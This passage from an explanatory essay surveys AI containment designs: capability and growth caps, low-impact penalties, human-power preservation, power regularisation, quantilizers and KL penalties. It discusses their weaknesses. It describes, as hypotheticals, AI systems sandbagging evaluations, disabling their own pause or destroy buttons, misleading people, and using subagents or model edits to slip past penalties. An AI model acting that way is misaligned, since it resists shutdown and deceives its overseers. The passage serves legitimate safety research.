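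The same fall in costs helps anyone who has to meet a lower limit. A hospital that must keep a diagnostic system above a certain score could do so a year later for a thirteenth of the price. The asymmetry arises because technical change is lowering costs. If chips became scarce and costs rose, the same spending cap would allow less capability, and the hospital would struggle to stay above its minimum score.

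Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of using models, not of training them, so it does not show how fast a cap on training budgets would weaken. A cap on computing operations might also last longer than one on dollars, because cheaper chips let a developer buy more operations with the same money but do not change how much a model can do with each operation. More efficient models would weaken both caps.

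The rate also varies between tests. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. A rate of 13-fold a year would have produced a fall of about 47-fold. The cost of dangerous abilities might fall faster or more slowly than either figure suggests. The estimate also applies only to scores that some model has already reached, so it does not predict when a new ability will first appear.

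### Legal limits on the growth of abilities

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In those 18 months, the cost of a given score would fall about 47-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

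To enforce such a limit, the government would need to measure ability at least twice and compare the results. A fair test of a single model can only underestimate its ability, but the difference between two underestimates can be too large or too small. A regulator comparing GPT-4 Turbo's hacking scores of 5% and 71% would have recorded a large increase in ability, although only the supporting software had changed. If testers brought out less of a newer model's ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, the regulator would miss real growth.

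Under a fixed cap, developers gain from scoring low on every test, but under a growth limit they would gain from scoring high on the first test and low on the second, so evaluators would have to put equal effort into both. Evaluators would also need to decide whether to count models that a company uses only internally, because a limit that covered only public releases would leave growth inside the company unrestricted.

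Whether a company had broken the law could depend on whether progress is measured in percentage points or in odds. If a model solves 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, its successor can gain at most 9.5 percentage points, but the odds, meaning the ratio of tasks solved to tasks failed, can rise without limit. K3 solved one task for every two it failed, which gives odds of 0.5. The odds were 4.3 for the released K3.1 Pro and 9.5 for the unrestricted version, so they grew 8.5-fold with the removal and 19-fold without it. The removal therefore cut the growth factor in odds by more than half, but it reduced the increase in percentage points by only a sixth.

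A limit on growth also doesn't limit how capable models can eventually become. If a law had let these odds no more than double each year, Moonshot would have needed about three years to go from K3 to K3.1 Pro. Moonshot actually released K3.1 Pro three months after the government testers published their assessment of K3.

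## Designs meant to make an upper limit hold

Legal limits on growth and penalties on attainable value both depend on someone measuring what a system could do. Some designs avoid that measurement, and others try to correct it. Both kinds leave the ability in the system and change the rule it follows, whereas data filtering tries to keep the system from gaining the ability.

### Penalising changes in the world

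Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, looked for a way to let a powerful AI pursue a simple goal, such as filtering spam, without changing anything else that matters. They gave it the score

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They cap u at a level the AI can easily approach but leave R uncapped, so that no amount of success can pay for a very large impact.

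R compares the world with the AI switched on to the world with it switched off. To make the second world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Any two such worlds differ in the positions of countless atoms, so the comparison covers only a list of variables chosen by the designer. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai, along with millions or billions of others. Hence the method's name, "twenty billion questions". If V is one combination of values for all the variables, then

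R = max over V of | P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if the AI is off) |

Because the formula compares probabilities, it barely penalizes accidental effects. Suppose the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the day of a very close election, and the voter's mood decides the result. Nobody could have predicted how the apricots would affect the vote, so the probabilities hardly change.

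The penalty is non-indexical, so it applies equally whether the agent or a subagent manipulates the Shanghai exchange. The drawback is that the two may gain the ability to do almost anything, as long as they don't use it. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, but they hope the penalty would stop it before it gained that control. Naiff and Goel agree that gains in power weaken this penalty, though they think this weakens relative reachability more.

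The formula can also miss large changes. Suppose the designer lists 30 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes". Each of the roughly one billion combinations then has a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces one variable to "yes", half the combinations become twice as likely and the rest become impossible, but no single probability changes by more than about one in a billion. Even if the AI fixes 20 of the 30 variables, R is only about 0.001. Comparing the variables one at a time would catch this, since each fixed variable would show a change of 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as only one option.

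They also consider measuring the AI's impact by how hard it would be to detect afterwards. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. The AI would estimate how much evidence from, say, fifty years in the future an ideal reasoner would need to reach ten-to-one odds on whether the AI had been active. Their formula gives a higher value when the AI is harder to detect, so its sign would have to be reversed for it to work as a penalty.

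The choice of variables matters in any version. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that notices its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that the designer must know something about what people value. They also note that the AI calculates the penalty from its own model of the world, which gives it a reason to alter the model until its plans look harmless.

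### What low impact costs in usefulness

Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the usual procedure of lowering μ until the AI acts is safe. A million small reductions might leave the AI idle, and the next might make it dangerous, with no useful stage in between. There may be no useful setting, because every useful action might count as high impact. If people learn that the AI has done anything, they will talk about it, and the news might change economic policy or the future of AI research.

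Some designs that penalize an AI for its impact on the world exempt particular effects from the penalty. The simplest exempts the AI's message to its operators by comparing only worlds in which the operators receive the same message. The AI can then say something useful, but nothing restricts the message's content, which could be dangerous.

A more careful version exempts one intended result from the penalty. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random device would choose instead if the AI were off. A year later, the operators announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. The penalty compares the world with the AI on to the world with it off, but only in cases where the operators announce success. With the AI off, that happens by luck one time in a thousand, and the world is otherwise ordinary. The AI can therefore pick the winning stock without a penalty, but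 it would be penalized if it also took over the exchange, because the world would then differ from the one in which the random device picked the winner.

Two restricted AIs can produce a large effect together. Suppose a laser is to deflect an asteroid, and one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so supplying a correct coordinate has little impact. But both AIs are on, so the laser hits. This stops working if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while seeing that it is on.

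These remedies all require the designer to specify the wanted effect in advance. The asteroid example also shows that several low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that nobody wanted, a danger Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge.

### Protecting people's power

Instead of limiting the AI's power, a designer could require that people's power not fall, which replaces an upper limit with a lower limit. Nayebi's objective of preserving access to the off switch is a narrow example. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to protect people's ability to pursue almost any goal.

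In their design, a robot never tries to learn what a person actually wants. It considers many goals the person might have and estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain each goal g if they tried. The person's power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Someone who can choose freely among eight goals has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If they can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, they can get any given outcome with probability ½. Squaring that probability gives ¼, so they have log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. The squaring makes reliable options count for more.

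The robot adds up −2^(−W) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits. This gives the most weight to people with the least power. A person who falls from 1 bit to 0 loses their last choice and lowers the total by 0.5. Another person who starts with 1 bit can raise the total by less than 0.5, however powerful they become, so their gain can't outweigh the loss. But two people's gains can outweigh it if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. With a higher setting of one parameter, it would take gains by more people to outweigh the loss.

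Heitzig and Potham tested the design in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although nobody had told it what the person wanted. The test had one robot and one person, and the robot could not build anything.

This robot tries to increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, mention that a designer could use their measure as a true lower limit, by forbidding the robot to let total power fall below its starting level. They warn that the robot might then have no permitted action. For example, if a drought is going to reduce everyone's options, the robot may be unable to keep total power above the limit.

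### Whether the guarantee carries over to people

Armstrong's guarantee for lower limits holds because an agent and a subagent working together can do at least as much as the agent alone. A person has no such guarantee, because a subagent can work against them.

The measure can still register the harm because it depends on what the person could attain given how the machines around them will behave. If a subagent locks someone in a room, that person's power falls, even if the agent that built the subagent is now idle. But the measure's accuracy depends on the robot's predictions. If the robot wrongly expects the subagent to leave the door open, it overestimates the person's power and can miss a breach of a lower limit.

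Help from the robot can cause the same problem. Suppose a person can attain four goals alone, which is 2 bits of power. After years of assistance, they can attain eight goals with the robot's help but only one without it. Their measured power has risen to 3 bits, while their power without the robot has fallen to 0. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people, which would give it a reason to keep people capable without its help.

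Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In their analysis, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. If its help is worth 2 bits to someone, they would lose those 2 bits permanently if it were destroyed, while the choice of whether to destroy it is worth at most 1 bit. The robot may also disable the pause button if it estimates that its help is valuable enough. A lower limit on people's power can therefore lead an AI to break an upper limit on its own independence.

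Protecting people does not keep the AI weak either. A robot doing research might share all its findings but be the only one able to understand some of them, so its power would grow faster than people's. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem as long as people gain too. They also expect the robot to mislead people about one another's behaviour if false beliefs would help people attain more goals.

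The designer must also decide who counts as a person. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* pointed out that a formula may treat people and subagents alike. If an agent could pass off its subagents as people, it might meet a lower limit by giving the subagents power. Heitzig and Potham's total partly prevents this, because a new member with unlimited power adds nothing to it. But a person with 0 bits of power contributes −1, so the total would improve if that person stopped counting. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could become a problem in large settings.

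### Limiting power among cooperating agents

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) defines an agent's power over a teammate as how much it could reduce the teammate's expected reward by acting with hostility for a single step. The paper compares workers on an assembly line with workers who each make a whole product. The line is more efficient, but any one worker can stop it.

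In the simplest game, an agent earns 3 from a trusting move, but a hostile partner can reduce this to 0. A guarded move earns 2 whatever the partner does. If λ is the weight on the partner's power, the trusting move is worth 3 − 3λ and the guarded move is worth 2, so the agent chooses the guarded move when λ is above one third, giving up a possible 3 for a guaranteed 2.

Li and Dennis proved that in any finite game the agents can settle into a stable set of policies of this kind. When they trained agents in a cooking game, the penalty reduced the agents' power over one another and prevented catastrophes when one agent departed from its usual behaviour. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) extends the measure to several hostile steps.

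If the protected reward belongs to a person, the penalty becomes an upper limit on the machines' power over that person. Subagents can get round this limit in two ways. One is possible because Li and Dennis average the power that the others hold when there are more than two agents. A single machine that could reduce the person's reward by 3 has an average power of 3, but if it builds nine harmless subagents, the average falls to 0.3. Li and Dennis leave the best way of combining these figures to later work, but using the largest figure instead of the average would close this loophole.

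The other loophole resembles the steering lock in Armstrong's button world. The measure compares an agent's expected behaviour with the worst it could do, so an agent whose every action would do someone 10 units of harm scores as having no power over them. A subagent built so that it can only do harm would therefore count as powerless.

### Choosing from what trusted people might do

A designer can also limit how hard an agent searches for the best plan. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a quantilizer, in a notice titled *New paper*. Taylor was concerned about an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash.

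A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as records of what careful people do. Let p(a) be the probability that the source takes action a. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward and keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q. It then picks one of these at random, in the original proportions. An action it keeps now has probability p(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0. If c(a) is the harm an action causes, and is never negative, then

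expected harm = Σ over kept actions of c(a) × p(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × Σ over all actions of c(a) × p(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from the trusted source. With q = 0.1 and a base harm of 0.001, the expected harm is at most 0.01.

The bound overestimates the harm, which is acceptable for an upper limit. It also covers subagents without having to define them. If the trusted people would build a dangerous subagent one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000, and any harm the subagent does later counts as harm from building it. The designer needs to know only that the trusted people rarely cause harms, not what those harms are.

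The limit holds only if harm cannot be negative. If the source has a 1% chance of causing a harm of 10 and a 1% chance of preventing a harm of 10, its average harm is 0. But the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the helpful ones, so its expected harm could be as high as 1.

The same arithmetic limits usefulness. If trusted people would think of a brilliant plan one time in a million, the quantilizer chooses it at most one time in 100,000. With q = 1, it just imitates those people. Quantilizing may still be a cautious designer's best option. As *when to use quantilization* explains, Taylor proved that quantilizing earns the most reward if no action may become more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under the trusted source. *explained simply quantilizers* describes an easier version that is almost as good. It draws N actions from the source and takes the best,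 so no action becomes more than N times as likely.

Repeated choices weaken the bound. Suppose a theft takes ten steps, each of which an honest worker takes one time in ten for innocent reasons. The worker would take all ten one time in ten billion. If stealing earns the most reward, a quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 separately at each step could take all ten every time. The designer can avoid this by applying q once to the whole plan, but then needs a trusted distribution over whole plans, and the agent cannot revise its plan as events unfold.

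### When the trusted source is itself a prediction

For most tasks the trusted distribution has to come from a model that predicts what people would do. Developers of language models use a related method. They start with a model that imitates text and train it for reward, with a penalty for departing from the original. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ base) = Σ over actions a of new(a) × log₂( new(a) / base(a) )

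For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, this is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. An allowance of 20 bits is enough for a model to always do something the base model does one time in a million.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitation is a poor substitute for the people it imitates. Suppose trusted people never take some disastrous action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because it can't be ruled out. An agent that copies the imitator exactly then has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the people.

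The main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred. It assumes an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward above all else. The two fit all data from before the event equally well, so if the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it still has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent with an allowance of 20 bits can therefore wait for the event and then pursue its reward without restraint, even if no person would ever have done so.

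More data hardly helps because, although it makes simple new events rarer, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem does not directly cover ordinary neural networks, and one of the quantities in its bound is hard to estimate. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent to seek reward, with a penalty for departing from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The model tended not to rule out simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this, with bad but not catastrophic results.

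A quantilizer is less exposed than an agent with a large allowance. If the imitator gives a disaster one chance in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 raises this to at most one in 100,000 for a single choice. But the bound on harm is now a multiple of the imitator's expected harm, which may be much higher than that of the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the method cannot be computed exactly in practice, and they could not test it.

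### Aiming for a target

An agent could also aim for a target instead of a maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein's cap on u partly achieves this, since the AI has little to gain once it comes close to the cap.

A target removes an agent's reason to produce more, but the agent still has a reason to become more certain that it has met the target. An agent that must make 100 paperclips and is 99% sure that it has done so can still improve its chances by recounting and guarding them. Cohen and colleagues argue similarly that an agent can be nearly certain of maximum reward in the long term only if it controls anything that might interfere, including people.

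The designer could let the agent stop at any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. The agent would then have no reason either to seek more control or to avoid it. If the task is to make at least 100 paperclips, building a subagent that makes as many as possible is an acceptable plan. Requiring exactly 100 rules out that subagent, but not one that seizes resources to keep checking the count. Unlike a quantilizer, this agent has no bound on how often it picks such a plan, unless the designer also specifies how it chooses among the acceptable ones.

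### Counting subagents in the measure

Measuring what the agent and its subagents could do together would remove the underestimate behind Armstrong's theorem, but designers would need a definition of a subagent, which they still lack.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) proposes a formal test for whether a system is an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A person who walks north to reach a shop would walk south if the shop were there instead, whereas a boulder would keep rolling whatever effect that had. The test uses causal models, which describe what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system, so an experimenter could in principle apply it by making such changes.

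Armstrong's subagent is a hard case for this test. Its program is fixed before it starts to move, so it would walk past the red button even if pressing it became the best way to do the task. On a narrow reading of the test, it is no more an agent than the boulder is. A broader reading includes the process that produced the subagent. The subagent then passes the test, because the agent would have written a different program if the buttons had worked differently. But a boulder that the agent aimed also passes, because the agent would have aimed it elsewhere.

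For an upper limit, counting too many things as subagents is safer than counting too few, because it makes the measured power too high. But almost anything useful an agent does starts some other process, so a penalty that treated every tool and message as a possible subagent would leave the agent little it could do.

Even with a perfect list of subagents, the designer would still have to decide what each could have done. One option is to count everything a subagent's hardware could do under any program. A robot beside the red button would then count as able to press it, whatever its actual program. This would catch the subagent in Armstrong's main example, but the agent could respond by building the restriction into the hardware, for instance with wheels that cannot turn. Under this rule, switching on an ordinary computer with an internet connection might also count as a large gain in power,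 because the computer could do an enormous amount under some program.

Leaving people out of the measure creates a loophole, because an agent can act through a person it has persuaded. But including them penalizes the agent for teaching someone a skill, which is the opposite of what Heitzig and Potham want. A designer who combined the two approaches would need to distinguish helping people from using them.

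| Design | What it limits | How it avoids the asymmetry | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-impact penalty | Changes in the world | It does not depend on who causes a change | The designer must choose the variables, and useful work changes the world too |
| Protecting people's power | Losses of people's options | It replaces the upper limit with a lower one | It can count the AI's help as people's own power, and the AI may resist being destroyed |
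| Quantilizer | Departures from trusted behaviour | It does not search for the best plan, and its bound on harm is an overestimate | Repeated choices weaken the bound, and an imitation may be less safe than the people it copies |
| Counting subagents | What the agent and its subagents could do together | It removes the underestimate | Nobody has a workable definition of a subagent or of what one could have done |
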